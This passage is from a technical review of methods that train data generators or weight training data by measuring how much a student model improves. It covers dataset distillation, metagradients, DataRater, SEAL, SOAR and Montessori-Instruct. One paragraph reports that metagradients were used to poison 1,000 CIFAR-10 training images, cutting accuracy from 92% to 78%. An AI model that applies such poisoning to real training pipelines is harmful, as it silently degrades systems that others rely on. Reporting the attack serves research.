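Wang and colleagues then averaged the loss over many random starting points. The images became easier to recognise but the task became harder, and a network trained on 100 of them reached about 80% accuracy. Wang and colleagues also proved that for a linear student with D weights, no set of fewer than D examples can produce the ideal weights in one step from every starting point. The one-weight student needs only one example. At a learning rate of 0.1, the question 3.16 with its correct answer, 9.49, takes the student to w = 3 from any starting weight, because ηa² equals 1 and the step cancels the starting weight.

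Later work on distillation often avoided differentiating through the whole training run. In *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories*, Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2022) recorded how networks' weights changed during training on real data, then optimised synthetic images to make a student's weights change in a similar way. The two-level problem has stayed the same, and *EVLF* (2026) states it almost identically for image datasets made by a generative model.

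### Generative teaching networks

Distillation adjusts a fixed set of images. Such, Rawal and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Teaching Networks*, trained a network to produce them, so that what it learned about one image could improve the others. The generator takes a vector of 128 random numbers and a label, such as "7", and outputs an image to go with that label. Each round of training on MNIST went as follows:

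1. Such and colleagues created a student with random weights and a randomly chosen number of units in each layer.
2. The student took 32 training steps, each on a batch of 128 generated images, or 4,096 images in all.
3. They measured its loss on a batch of real training images.
4. They differentiated that loss back through all 32 steps and into the generator, and updated the generator's parameters. The same calculation also adjusted the student's learning rate and momentum.

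Using a new student every round kept the generator from relying on one set of starting weights. Such and colleagues tuned their settings on a separate validation set and reported accuracy on the standard MNIST test set.

At first, training diverged whenever the number of student steps increased, even after the metagradient was combined with a second estimate made by randomly perturbing the generator's parameters. Weight normalisation mostly solved this. It writes each weight vector W as g·V/‖V‖, separating its length g from its direction V, and trains g and V instead of W. Across 20 runs with different settings, the final losses were lower and much less sensitive to the settings, and the second estimate was no longer necessary.

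Such and colleagues also tested how much control the generator should have over the order of the data it produces. In three of the four variants, they replaced the random input vectors with vectors that the metagradient adjusted along with the generator.

| Variant | Inputs to the generator | Order of presentation |
|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | New random vectors every time | Random |
| All shuffled | 4,096 learned vectors | Random |
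| Shuffled batches | 32 learned batches of 128 | Fixed within batches, which come in random order |
| Full curriculum | 32 learned batches of 128 | Completely fixed |

The full curriculum produced the best students and no curriculum produced the worst, although only the version with no curriculum could keep producing new images. Learning the order added almost no overhead. A fixed order also suits a short training run, because the generator can tailor an image to a student that has just trained on 20 particular batches.

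After 32 steps, students taught by the full curriculum were significantly more accurate than students given real images or images distilled by the method of Wang and colleagues. Training the generator took about an hour on one graphics processor. When Such and colleagues let students train for more steps than the generator had been trained for, the students kept improving on its data, but students given real data overtook them. Such and colleagues had expected this. They aimed to bring a new network to a useful level in as few steps as possible, and they state that the best final accuracy was not important to them.

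In a small experiment, the generator wrote one batch of 512 examples, each pairing a situation with an action. After a single training step on that batch, a new network could balance a simulated pole on a cart almost perfectly. The simulator was not differentiable, so Such and colleagues used a policy gradient for the outer loss and differentiated only through the student.

### Ranking network designs

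Fast learning is valuable in architecture search, where a program proposes hundreds of network designs and the goal is to find which would do best after full training. Such and colleagues trained a generator for CIFAR-10 on small, simple networks, then used its images to train each candidate design for 128 steps. If designs that did well after those steps also did well after long training on real photographs, the short test could replace most of the full training runs.

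The rank correlation between the short test and 100 passes through the real data was 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Among the half of the designs that scored best on the short test, it was 0.56. Three passes through the real data gave 0.52 and took about nine times as much compute for each design. Such and colleagues do not say whether the 0.52 also covers only the top half. If it covers all the designs, it should be compared with 0.36, which would mean that three passes through the real data predicted the final ranking better than the short test did.

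They then searched 800 random designs and trained the winner fully on real data.

| Random search using | Final error | Cost of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Generated data | 3.84% ± 0.06 | 0.67 GPU-days |
| Real data | 3.88% ± 0.08 | 10 GPU-days |
| Weights shared between designs | 3.92% | 0.25 GPU-days |

The difference of 0.04 points is four test images in 10,000. The ± figures come from training the same winning design five times, and each search ran only once, so luck in the search could easily explain the ranking. The result supports the claim that generated data found an equally good design in a fifteenth of the computing time. Half of the 0.67 GPU-days went on training the generator, which a second search could reuse. Sharing weights took even less computing time and came close in accuracy, but it works only when the candidate designs have similar parts.

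Differentiating through 32 or 128 steps was practical because the students were small. Such and colleagues stored the student's weights after each step and recomputed everything else, and the metagradient then took about 2.5 times as long to compute as ordinary gradients. Medvedev and D'yakonov (2022), in *Learning to Generate Synthetic Training Data using Gradient Matching and Implicit Differentiation*, looked for ways to train such generators with fewer computing resources. One is gradient matching, which chooses synthetic data whose gradient at each step points the same way as the gradient from real data, and requires no pass back through earlier steps. In their comparison on MNIST, where every method had about 15 minutes to prepare its data, students trained on images made by gradient matching reached 94.9% accuracy. Students trained with a generator that used full differentiation reached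 92.0%, and that method needed nearly twice the memory. However, gradient matching is a proxy reward because it doesn't measure how well the trained student performs.

### Why the method fails for text

A pixel can become slightly darker, but a language model has to choose discrete tokens. If a small change in θ raises a token's probability from 0.30 to 0.31, the text usually stays the same, and when it does change, one token is replaced by another. The last factor in the chain rule, ∂x/∂θ, is therefore zero or undefined. Feeding the student a blend of several tokens' embeddings would restore the derivative, but the blend wouldn't correspond to a sentence that anyone could read or give to a different model. Wang and colleagues had a mild form of this problem with their labels, which they held fixed.

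The other derivatives in the chain still exist, so we can still compute the derivative with respect to an example's weight. In the worked example, a weight v would multiply the student's step, and the derivative at v = 1 is −1.4 × 0.6 = −0.84, so the point helped. But this number only measures the effect of the example as it stands, and doesn't indicate that b should be larger. Thrush and colleagues trained their generator on such measurements, so it had to find better examples by trial and error.

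A feedback score that is not smooth can often be replaced with a smooth substitute. Driss and colleagues wanted a model whose scores would rank chatbots in the same order as human voters did. Ranks change in jumps, so they used a formula in which one chatbot overtakes another gradually. Their results show that a score can be useful for choosing a student's data even when it is a poor training objective. Weighting the training examples to improve the smoothed ranking raised the rank correlation on unseen data from 0.54 to 0.63, but training the model directly on the smoothed ranking lowered the correlation to 0.33.

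### Metagradients for large students

Since 2025, researchers have computed metagradients with respect to weights on existing examples for language models with billions of parameters. Engstrom and colleagues reduced the memory required with an algorithm called REPLAY, which saves only a few checkpoints. When the backward pass needs the student's parameters from a step that wasn't saved, REPLAY repeats the training from the nearest earlier checkpoint. Every source of randomness must be fixed so that the repeat is exact. If training has T steps and each stretch is divided into k parts, REPLAY keeps roughly k log<sub>k</sub> T copies of the student and carries out 1 + log<sub>k</sub> T training runs' worth of steps. For 1,000 steps and k = 10, that means about 30 copies instead of 1,000, but four runs' worth of steps instead of one. Differentiating each step adds further computing time, partly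 because the fast software for ordinary training does not support these calculations.

Even an exact derivative can be useless. For example, Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training often gave infinite metagradients, so they devised a test of whether a training procedure is smooth enough for metagradients to be useful. They change the data slightly in some direction, change it again by the same amount, and check whether the student's parameters move the same way both times. This takes three training runs and doesn't require computing any metagradients. For an image network, widening the layers, scaling down the final output and moving a normalisation step all made training smoother, with little loss of accuracy.

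They then used metagradients to choose data for Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, from a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples. To save compute, they trained only a small set of added parameters, a technique called LoRA. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 41.2% with all the data, 41.8% with the best earlier selection method and 42.5% with theirs. On a set of reasoning tasks, their method raised accuracy from 35.2% to 36.7%, while the earlier method did not improve it. These improvements are modest, but the gains were larger in a competition to select image–caption pairs from the internet. There, their method improved on the previous best method by about as much as that method had improved on random selection.

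The same team also showed that metagradients can do much more when the data is continuous. They used them to alter the pixels of 1,000 of the 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images so as to lower the trained network's accuracy as much as possible, and it fell from 92% to 78%. The strongest earlier attack had lowered accuracy by less than one point.

The amount of computation also depends on how many results one wants to explain. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, note that each prediction normally needs its own backward pass through training, and they approximate the attributions for many predictions from a few passes over mixtures of them. An improvement reward needs only one pass, because the average feedback loss is a single number. *GUILD* (2026) uses REPLAY in this way to find which demonstrations improve a policy trained by imitation.

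A separate weight for each example can't be applied to text that a generator hasn't written yet. In *DataRater*, Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) instead trained a 50-million-parameter model to rate a text's value for training. The ratings determined how much each text in a batch counted towards a student's update. After two updates, they measured the student's loss on held-out text and backpropagated it through those updates to train the rater. They used eight 400-million-parameter students and restarted them from time to time, so that the rater was trained with students at different stages.

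Once trained, the rater filters data by discarding the texts it rates lowest. The best fraction to discard was 75% for the Pile, a large and loosely filtered collection, and 10% for C4, a cleaner one. Filtering let new models with 1 billion parameters reach the same performance with up to 46.6% less computing, including the computing used to run the rater. Training the rater took 58.4% as much computing as training one such model, so even in the best case it saves computing overall only if it is used for at least two models. Filtering improved 73 of 84 results across three collections, four model sizes and seven measures, though the gains on C4 were slight.

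Calian and colleagues tried differentiating through one, two, four and eight updates and found that two worked about as well as more. Driss and colleagues compared very short stretches of updates with long ones and found that the long ones worked better. The results may differ because the two teams wanted to learn different things. Calian and colleagues' rater learned to reject garbled characters and tables of random numbers, which harm a student at any stage and show their effect at once. Driss and colleagues were looking for preferences that would help in science and coding, where the value of one record may appear only in combination with many others.

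Driss and colleagues also learned a rule for weighting unseen examples, and they tested weights on a mixture of 45,000 preference labels from people and 110,000 from Gemini 3 Flash. The mixture gave a worse result than the human labels alone when all examples had equal weight, but did better than either source with learned weights. Gemini wrote only the labels, though, and the texts came from existing conversations. Calian and colleagues left synthetic text to future work. They ran metagradients with students of 27 billion parameters, but only by training a small set of added parameters, and they consider it an open question whether the method can scale to full training of the largest models.

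## Training copies of the student and comparing their scores

A developer who can't differentiate through a student's training can still run the training and measure how much the student improves. This is the direct method for text. A separate copy of the student trains on each batch, and every example in the batch receives that copy's gain as its reward, as in the opening example with four batches of mathematics exercises.

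If the generator writes g batches, X<sub>1</sub> to X<sub>g</sub>, the update moves its parameters θ in the direction

$$\sum_{k=1}^{g}\big(R_k-\bar R_{-k}\big)\sum_{x\in X_k}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x)$$

where R<sub>k</sub> is the gain from batch k and R̄<sub>−k</sub> is the average gain from the other batches, the comparison that RLOO uses. The student's training enters only through the number R<sub>k</sub>, so neither the training nor the score has to be smooth.

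The inner sum gives every example in a batch the same reward, which wastes a lot of information. Suppose each of 64 examples has a small effect on the student, and that these effects vary independently and add up. The correlation between one example's effect and its batch's reward is then 1/√64, or 1/8. Even if the developer measures the gain perfectly, an example's own effect accounts for only 1/64 of the variation in its reward, and the other 63 examples account for the rest. Smaller batches would tie each example's reward more closely to its own effect, but they also change the student less, so the gain is harder to detect. Other methods score examples one at a time with less compute, though they can miss the combined effects of examples.

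### Simulated traffic

Ruiz, Schulter and Chandraker (2018), in *Learning To Simulate*, used the direct method with a traffic simulator as the generator. They trained a short list of the simulator's settings, such as the probability of a car on each stretch of road, the mix of car types and the weather. In each round they sampled several variations of the current settings, rendered a set of images with each one, and trained an image network on each set. Each network's accuracy on validation images was the reward. They updated the settings with REINFORCE, comparing each reward with a moving average of earlier ones.

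Ruiz and colleagues tested the method by training networks to mark the pixels that belong to cars in real street photographs. The score was the overlap between the marked and true areas, divided by the total area the two cover. A network trained on images from the learned settings scored 0.579. Random settings gave 0.480, even after they had picked the best of 600 networks on validation images, and a random search over settings gave 0.407. Training on 982 real photographs gave 0.778, so the simulator was far from replacing real data.

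In a fully simulated version of the task, the learned settings trained better networks than the settings that had produced the validation images, so the best training data need not look like the test data. In a car-counting task, the reward could guide the simulator even when students made only a single pass through the data or trained on datasets of only 20 images. Ruiz and colleagues warn that harder tasks may need longer student runs.

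*AutoSimulate* (Behl, Baydin and colleagues, 2020) avoids training several networks for every update by replacing the objective with a differentiable approximation that needs only one training run per update. It found good simulator settings up to 50 times faster.

### SEAL

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to text with a system called SEAL, in which one language model is both generator and student. The model reads a short passage and lists the passage's implications, without seeing the questions that will be used to test the student. A copy of the model trains on the list and then answers those questions about the passage without seeing the passage itself. The copy's accuracy is the reward for the list.

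One round used 50 passages, with five lists per passage and three training runs per list, for a total of 750 student runs. Each run took 30 to 45 seconds, and a round took about six hours on two H100 graphics processors. GRPO and PPO, a related reinforcement learning method, were unstable, so Zweiger and colleagues used a simpler update. For each passage, they kept the list with the highest average score, then trained the generator to imitate those 50 lists. This update ignores the other lists, whereas a policy gradient would make the generator less likely to produce them. Because the generator and student were the same model, each update also changed the student. Rewards measured on the previous version were then out of date, so they had to collect new ones every round.

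After two rounds they tested the generator, built on Qwen2.5-7B, on 200 new passages with 974 questions.

| The student's training data | Accuracy, one passage at a time | Accuracy, all 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and implications from the untrained generator | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications from GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
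| Passage and implications from the trained generator | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The rewards came only from students that trained on one passage at a time. The trained generator still did best when a student trained on all 200 passages together, but its lead over the untrained generator shrank from 7.3 points to 2.8.

Changing the prompt improved accuracy at least as much as training the generator did. Zweiger and colleagues noticed that their trained generator could write much longer lists, so they asked the untrained one for a long list, and accuracy rose from 39.7% to 49.3%. Asking it to rewrite the passage in several ways gave 49.4%. Two rounds of training with the original prompt had reached only 47.0%. Training also helped with the new prompts, raising accuracy to 55.6% with the rewriting prompt and 51.8% with the long-list prompt. Across the five prompts they tried, two rounds added between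 2.5 and 11.4 points. Developers who compare a trained generator with only one untrained prompt may therefore credit the reward with an improvement they could have got by rewording the prompt.

In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) had the model look for a better prompt itself. In each round, Qwen3-8B wrote five prompts along with training settings, and the researchers scored the resulting data on 750 trained copies. The best version reached 45.1% on validation questions, compared with 50.3% for the human-written rewriting prompt. The model's prompts also quickly became similar to one another.

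In a second SEAL experiment, the generator chose how to transform the examples in visual puzzles and what learning rate to use, but wrote no examples of its own. After training, 29 of its 40 attempts (72.5%) led a student to the right answer, compared with 20% before. The attempts covered eight puzzles, which Zweiger and colleagues had picked because a known configuration could solve them.

The reward in SEAL covers only the passage the student has just studied, so it does not penalize forgetting earlier ones. When Zweiger and colleagues had one model learn a series of passages in turn, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined.

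### SOAR

Sundaram and colleagues designed SOAR for problems that a student almost never solves, where direct reinforcement learning stalls. They wanted to know whether a model could overcome this by writing easier exercises for itself.

The generator and the student both started as copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The problems came from three competition mathematics datasets, MATH, HARP and OlympiadBench. Sundaram and colleagues had the model attempt each problem 128 times and kept only the ones it failed every time. This left 719 problems from MATH, 1,428 from HARP and 316 from OlympiadBench. They used half of each set for training and feedback and held out the other half for testing. They drew the MATH problems only from its official test portion, because the model scored 60% on the official training portion and 37% on the test portion, so it had probably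 seen some of the training problems before.

In each round the generator wrote 256 problems with answers, in four batches of 64. Its prompt, which never changed, listed seven topics and asked for an original problem that needs at least two or three steps. The prompt gave no examples because the generator had often copied them in early trials. Four copies of the student trained separately on each batch by reinforcement learning, for ten updates of eight problems each. They earned most of their reward for matching the generator's unchecked answers. All 16 copies then attempted the same 64 hard problems, newly drawn each round from the training half. The average gain of a batch's four copies became the reward for all 64 problems in that batch.

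The student normally returned to its starting weights after each round. But if the average reward over the last three rounds exceeded 0.01, a gain of one percentage point, SOAR promoted a trained copy to be the new starting student. It took the batch with the highest reward and, of the four copies trained on it, chose the one with the median gain. It also added that batch to a collection of kept problems. Runs lasted up to 200 rounds and had at most four promotions, so the collections that Sundaram and colleagues tested held 128 to 256 problems.

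When the generator's output broke the required format, the program discarded it and sampled again. This changes the distribution of the problems, but Sundaram and colleagues proved that it doesn't change the update. If S is the set of correctly formatted outputs, resampling gives each output x in S the log-probability log π(x) − log π(S). The second term is the same for every x, and RLOO's weights on the outputs sum to zero, so the term cancels. They also tried asking the generator for the question first and the answer in a second step, which made the filter unnecessary, but those runs stalled after at most one promotion.

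Sundaram and colleagues tested the kept problems by training fresh students on them together with the hard training problems. They measured pass@32, the share of test problems that a student solves at least once in 32 attempts. The table gives averages and standard deviations across students.

| Fresh student's training data | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 ± 1.3 | 6.4 ± 0.0 | 5.8 ± 1.0 |
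| Hard problems only | 9.6 ± 2.6 | 8.2 ± 1.0 | 6.9 ± 2.7 |
| Hard problems and SOAR's kept problems | 18.9 ± 5.3 | 12.3 ± 2.0 | 10.6 ± 2.7 (kept on MATH), 12.0 ± 3.0 (kept on HARP) |
| Hard problems and 128 from a generator rewarded for difficulty | 14.1 ± 7.5 | 9.6 ± 2.1 | 9.1 ± 5.2 |
| Hard problems and 128 real MATH problems | 21.8 ± 0.9 | 11.9 ± 0.9 | 14.6 ± 1.4 |
| Hard problems and all 6,750 MATH training problems | 22.0 ± 2.4 | 16.2 ± 0.4 | 13.1 ± 0.9 |

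Training on the kept problems raised pass@32 by 9.3 points on MATH and 4.2 on HARP (4.1 from the rounded figures above), compared with training on the hard problems alone. The relative gains are large, but the student started from a very low score. On a single attempt, it went from solving 0.5% of the MATH problems to 1.7%, and from 0.4% to 0.7% on HARP.

An untrained student scores above zero on problems it had failed 128 times. Sundaram and colleagues explain that the test used new random samples, and that 128 failures don't prove a problem impossible. A problem that the model solves on average once in 400 attempts has a 73% chance of being failed 128 times and so passing the filter, and then an 8% chance of being solved within 32 attempts.

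Extra compute didn't seem to explain the gain. When Sundaram and colleagues quadrupled the number of attempts per problem in direct training on MATH, pass@32 rose only to 12.4%, and training for longer made the results worse. The comparison was still unequal, because a SOAR run used 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or about 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours, while an ordinary direct run took about 96.

On MATH, a developer with 128 real problems of suitable difficulty would have done better to use those than anything SOAR generated. On HARP, SOAR's problems matched 128 real problems from MATH and beat 128 from HARP, which gave only 8.7%. SOAR is therefore most useful to someone who has only hard problems.

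It's less clear how much the reward contributed, because the untrained generator could already write useful exercises. Some students taught by the untrained generator did as well as students taught by the trained one, but their results varied more, especially on MATH. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that training made the generator write good exercises more reliably but did not give it a new ability. The trained generator was no better than the original model at solving the hard problems, which they take as evidence that writing a useful curriculum and solving the problems it leads to are separate abilities.

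For each benchmark, the results for kept problems come from two of the four trained generators, the ones whose runs had several promotions. This selection could have inflated the results, but when Sundaram and colleagues sampled 128 new problems from each of the four generators, the students reached 19.1% on MATH and 11.2% on HARP, close to the kept-problem results.

On OlympiadBench, which was not used to compute the rewards, the problems kept on MATH raised scores by 3.7 points and those kept on HARP raised them by 5.1. The paper's main text gives gains of 6 and 3 points, but its full results support 3.7 and 5.1. The standard deviations are about 3 points, so these gains are only suggestive. They are also weak evidence that the reward itself helped, because students taught by the untrained generator had much the same learning curves on this benchmark.

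### Varied questions with wrong answers

For comparison, Sundaram and colleagues trained other generators on a proxy reward for difficulty. This reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of the student's 32 attempts that match the generator's answer, or zero if none match. It is 0.97 for a question the student gets right once in 32 attempts and only 0.5 for one it gets right half the time, although Sundaram and colleagues describe it as a reward for moderate difficulty. The results are therefore weak evidence about a reward that peaks at a success rate of 50%.

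They compared the variety of the questions using the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set effectively contains. The score is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues of K/n, where K is a matrix of the similarities between each pair of questions and n is the number of questions. A set of 128 questions scores 1 if they are all identical and 128 if they have nothing in common. They also had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether each question made sense and whether its answer was right.

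| Source of the questions | Vendi score | Well posed | Correctly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 34.9 | 53.6% | 23.2% |
| Generator trained by SOAR | 32.0 (MATH), 34.7 (HARP) | 70.0% | 36.5% |
| Problems kept by SOAR | 28.3 | 64.6% | 32.8% |
| Generator rewarded for difficulty | 10.8 | 63.5% | 55.5% |

The generators trained on measured gains produced output about as varied as the original model's, while those rewarded for difficulty lost roughly 70% of their variety. (For the kept problems, the paper's text gives a Vendi score of 31.75 instead of 28.3.) Data from one of the three generators rewarded for difficulty barely improved students on any benchmark, though others did very well, which explains the wide spread in their results.

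Only 32.8% of the kept problems had a correct answer. A quarter had an arithmetic error, and nearly a third were ambiguous or lacked necessary information. One problem was to solve f(x) = (x² + 1)/(x − 1) for x, but it gave no value for f(x). The answer supplied with it was 2.

Sundaram and colleagues infer that a question's structure matters more than the correctness of its answer when a student is stuck, because the difficulty-rewarded generators wrote more correct answers but worse training data. But those generators' questions were also far less varied, so the comparison can't separate the effect of correctness from the effect of variety. Training another student on the kept problems with corrected answers would test the effect of correctness directly, but they do not report doing this. They also don't establish how a wrong answer helps. The student earned a small reward for putting its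 final answer in the required form, even when the answer didn't match. But students trained only on the hard problems earned the same reward, so practice with the format alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

Anyone who reuses these problems should assume that most of the answers are wrong. They are unsuitable as a benchmark, and a student trained to imitate the answers would copy the errors. Even reinforcement learning could go badly with a stronger student, because the student would often solve a problem correctly and be marked wrong. The original 3-billion-parameter student may have escaped much of this harm by rarely producing either the correct answer or the one supplied with the problem. A careful developer would remove the ambiguous questions, have a stronger solver redo the rest, and check a sample by hand, because a language model also did the audit. The cleaned collection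 would then need testing with a fresh student, since SOAR measured the gain from the flawed version and the corrections might raise or lower it.

### A reimplementation that got worse

*CompassPlay* reports rebuilding SOAR for a different model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which wrote and solved programming tasks. The feedback set consisted of about 370 mathematics problems that this model had failed in all 32 attempts, and each round used 92 of them.

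With the generator rewarded for the student's measured improvement, average accuracy fell from 46.6% to 42.2% on three coding benchmarks and from 40.5% to 33.2% on five mathematics benchmarks over 20 rounds, which took 109 GPU-hours. A proxy reward for difficulty, used with the same model and much of the same software, raised accuracy to 57.6% on coding and 47.9% on mathematics in 71 GPU-hours. Sundaram and colleagues found the opposite when they compared the two kinds of reward.

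The reimplementation had no public code to work from, and the result comes from a single run. *CompassPlay* lists five deviations from the original recipe:

- The students learned with a different algorithm, REINFORCE++, from one attempt per problem.
- Each student update used only one type of problem.
- The measured gain replaced the generator's entire reward, where the plan had been to replace only the part for difficulty.
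- When a student was promoted, the generator skipped its own update for that round.
- Promotion carried over the student's weights but not the state of its optimiser.

Perhaps more important than any of these differences, a single set of weights served as both generator and student here, whereas Sundaram and colleagues kept them as separate models. Each update that taught the model to write problems also changed how it solved them, and could have made it worse at solving. The run was also short. In the example HARP run that Sundaram and colleagues plot, the reward fluctuated at first and the first promotion came at about round 27, so a run that stopped after 20 rounds would have missed it.

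The failed run shows that SOAR's recipe is fragile, or at least hard to transfer, though it doesn't refute SOAR. It also shows that each round supplies little information, since the 256 problems in a round received only two to four different rewards.

### How much of one round is luck

A student's score can change even when its training data is useless, because any training disturbs its answers a little. Suppose that each of 64 feedback questions has a 0.05 probability of going from wrong to right and a 0.05 probability of going from right to wrong. The change on one question then has a mean of zero and a variance of 0.10. If the questions vary independently, the standard deviation of the measured gain is

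$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{64\times0.10}}{64}\approx0.040$$

or 4.0 percentage points. With four useless batches the highest gain will usually be above zero, and for a normal distribution it averages 1.03 standard deviations. The best useless batch would therefore appear to gain about 4.1 points, and the update would make all 64 of its examples more likely.

Training four copies on each batch and averaging their gains halves both standard deviations, to about 2.0 points, provided the copies' errors are independent. If one batch has a true gain of 2 points and another has none, the useful batch gets the higher reward 64% of the time with one copy per batch and 76% of the time with four. Reducing the standard deviations to 1 point would take 16 copies per batch.

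A probability of 0.05 is too high for SOAR's hardest problems, since a student that solves only 1% or 2% of them can't lose 5%. With a probability of 0.01 in each direction, the standard deviation is 1.8 points for one copy and 0.9 for the average of four. The promotion rule averages 48 runs over three rounds. If all the runs were independent, useless data would almost never push that average above the one-point threshold at a probability of 0.01, and would do so in about 4% of rounds at 0.05.

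The runs within a round aren't fully independent, because all 16 copies are tested on the same 64 questions and compared with the same starting score. If the starting student scored low on those questions by chance, every batch appears to improve it. This error cancels out in the generator's update, but it can trigger a promotion without any real improvement.

SEAL makes each choice on even less evidence, because a passage has only about five questions. Suppose five lists are equally good, and a student trained on any of them has an independent 40% chance of answering each question correctly. The average of three runs then has a standard deviation of nearly 13 points, and the winning list would appear about 15 points better than it is. SEAL can still make progress because the generator imitates 50 winners at once. The effects of luck tend to cancel out across the winners because they aren't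 tied to any particular way of writing, while a feature that really helps, such as more detail, is more common among the winners than among all the lists. SOAR's collection of kept problems is less protected from luck because it consists of only two to four winning batches, so one lucky batch could be half of it.

Developers can also reduce the noise by asking more feedback questions. Quadrupling the number of questions halves the standard deviation, just as quadrupling the number of copies does, and usually takes less time. In the reimplementation, ten student updates took about 108 seconds and a test on 92 questions took 20. Four times as many questions would add at most 60 seconds per copy, while three more copies would add 384. However, only more copies can average out luck in the training itself, such as a run in which the student finds a good approach early and improves on many questions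 together. Larger samples from a small feedback set also repeat the same questions more often, which gives the generator more opportunity to overfit to them.

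## Scoring single examples without a full training run

A reward shared by 64 exercises carries little information about any one of them, and training a separate copy of the student on every exercise would take far too long. Gradients give a faster estimate of how much each exercise would help. One pass through the student shows the direction in which training on an exercise would move the student's weights, and another shows the direction that would improve its performance on the feedback set. The more closely the two directions agree, the more the exercise should help.

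### The first-order estimate

Let w be the student's weights, g the gradient of its loss on an example x, and G the gradient of its loss L on the feedback set, both taken at w. One step of plain gradient descent on x moves the weights from w to w − ηg, where η is the learning rate. If the step is small, the feedback loss changes almost in a straight line, and a first-order Taylor expansion gives

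$$L(w)-L(w-\eta g)\approx\eta\,g\cdot G$$

The inner product g·G multiplies the two gradients coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. Training on x should lower the feedback loss if the inner product is positive and raise it if negative. The estimate leaves out the curvature of L, whose effect grows with the square of the step. For the one-weight student and its practice point (a = 2, b = 5), the two gradients are −6 and −2, so the estimated fall in loss is 0.1 × 12 = 1.2, compared with an actual fall of 1.02.

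With two weights, a gradient's length and direction can vary independently. Suppose the feedback loss is ½(w₁² + w₂²) and the student is at (3, 4), so the loss is 12.5 and G is (3, 4). Example A has a short gradient that points in the same direction as G. Example B has a gradient ten times as long that points 53 degrees away from G.

| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient g | (0.6, 0.8) | (10, 0) |
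| Inner product with G | 5 | 30 |
| Cosine with G | 1 | 0.6 |
| Estimated fall in loss, η = 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Actual fall in loss, η = 0.1 | 0.495 | 2.5 |
| Actual fall in loss, η = 1 | 4.5 | −20 (a rise) |

At the lower learning rate, B is the better example for this one step, so the inner product ranks the two correctly. At the higher rate, the estimated fall in loss for B is 30, but the student overshoots and its loss rises by 20. A generator trained on the inner product can also easily earn more reward by writing garbled questions or wrong answers, which can surprise the student and produce very long gradients. Many training procedures also limit how far one example can move the student, and if both steps had the same small length, A would lower the loss by two thirds more than B.

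The cosine divides the inner product by the lengths of both gradients, so only direction counts. This creates the opposite weakness, because a gradient of (0.006, 0.008) scores a perfect 1, the same as A, although it would move the student only a hundredth as far. An exercise the student has already mastered can produce a gradient this small, so a cosine reward needs a separate rule to exclude exercises that are too easy.

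When the student learns by reinforcement learning, another reason to use the cosine is that it ignores the gradient's length. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the student's rewards on each problem, which lengthens the gradient most for problems that the student nearly always or nearly never solves. With many attempts per problem, the factor is 2 for a problem solved half the time and 3.3 for one solved a tenth of the time. *GradAlign* (2026), a method for choosing among existing problems, includes a proof that this normalisation changes the length of the expected gradient but not its direction. The proof covers only binary (right or wrong) rewards, and a counterexample shows that the result does not hold for rewards in general.

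### Meta Pseudo Labels

*Meta Pseudo Labels* (Pham, Dai and colleagues, 2020) trains a teacher network to label images, using the effect of its labels on a student network after one training step. The teacher predicts labels for unlabelled images, and the student takes one step on those predictions. The teacher then learns from the student's loss on a batch of images with known labels.

Pham and colleagues judged the teacher's labels by the student's next training step instead of its full course of training. They treated the student's current weights as fixed, even though the teacher's earlier labels had shaped them. The student takes the next step anyway, so the feedback adds little computation.

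If the teacher gives the student a probability for every class, the whole calculation is differentiable. In the large experiments the teacher picked one label per image to save memory, which made the calculation non-differentiable, so Pham and colleagues used a variant of REINFORCE. Differentiating the one-step objective gives a reward of η g·G′ for each label, where g is the student's gradient on the image with that label and G′ is the feedback gradient after the step. This is the first-order estimate, except that one of the gradients is taken slightly later.

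In a small artificial test, 2,000 points formed two crescent-shaped groups, and only six had labels. In a typical run with a fixed teacher, the student copied the teacher's mistakes and misclassified half the points. With feedback, it found the right boundary. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the student reached 73.9% accuracy using a tenth of the labels. UDA, which Pham and colleagues also used to help train the teacher, reached 68.1% on its own. Each of these two results comes from a single run. A much larger version with extra unlabelled images reached 90.2% on the full ImageNet benchmark, 1.6 percentage points above the previous record.

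### Montessori-Instruct: one real step per example

A language model that writes whole examples has far more freedom than a network that chooses labels. In *Montessori-Instruct*, Li, Yu and Xiong (2024) measured the effect of each generated example directly. They trained the student for one step on a single instruction and its response, measured its loss on a reference set, and then restored its earlier weights. The example's influence is the loss before the step minus the loss after it. This measurement includes the effect of curvature, which the inner product of gradients omits, and it uses the student's real optimiser.

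The generator was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the main student was the 8-billion-parameter base model of the same family. After a warm-up on 1,000 examples, Li and colleagues scored about 10,000 more. They then formed 6,792 pairs, each with one instruction that had lowered the loss and one that had raised it, both written in response to the same prompt. They trained the generator on the pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

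$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^+)}{\pi_0(x^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^-)}{\pi_0(x^-)}\right)$$

Here x⁺ is the helpful instruction, x⁻ is the harmful one, π<sub>0</sub> is the generator before training, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how far the generator may move from π<sub>0</sub>. DPO makes x⁺ more probable relative to x⁻ without a policy gradient. But it discards the size of each influence, so an instruction that barely helped counts as much as one that helped a lot.

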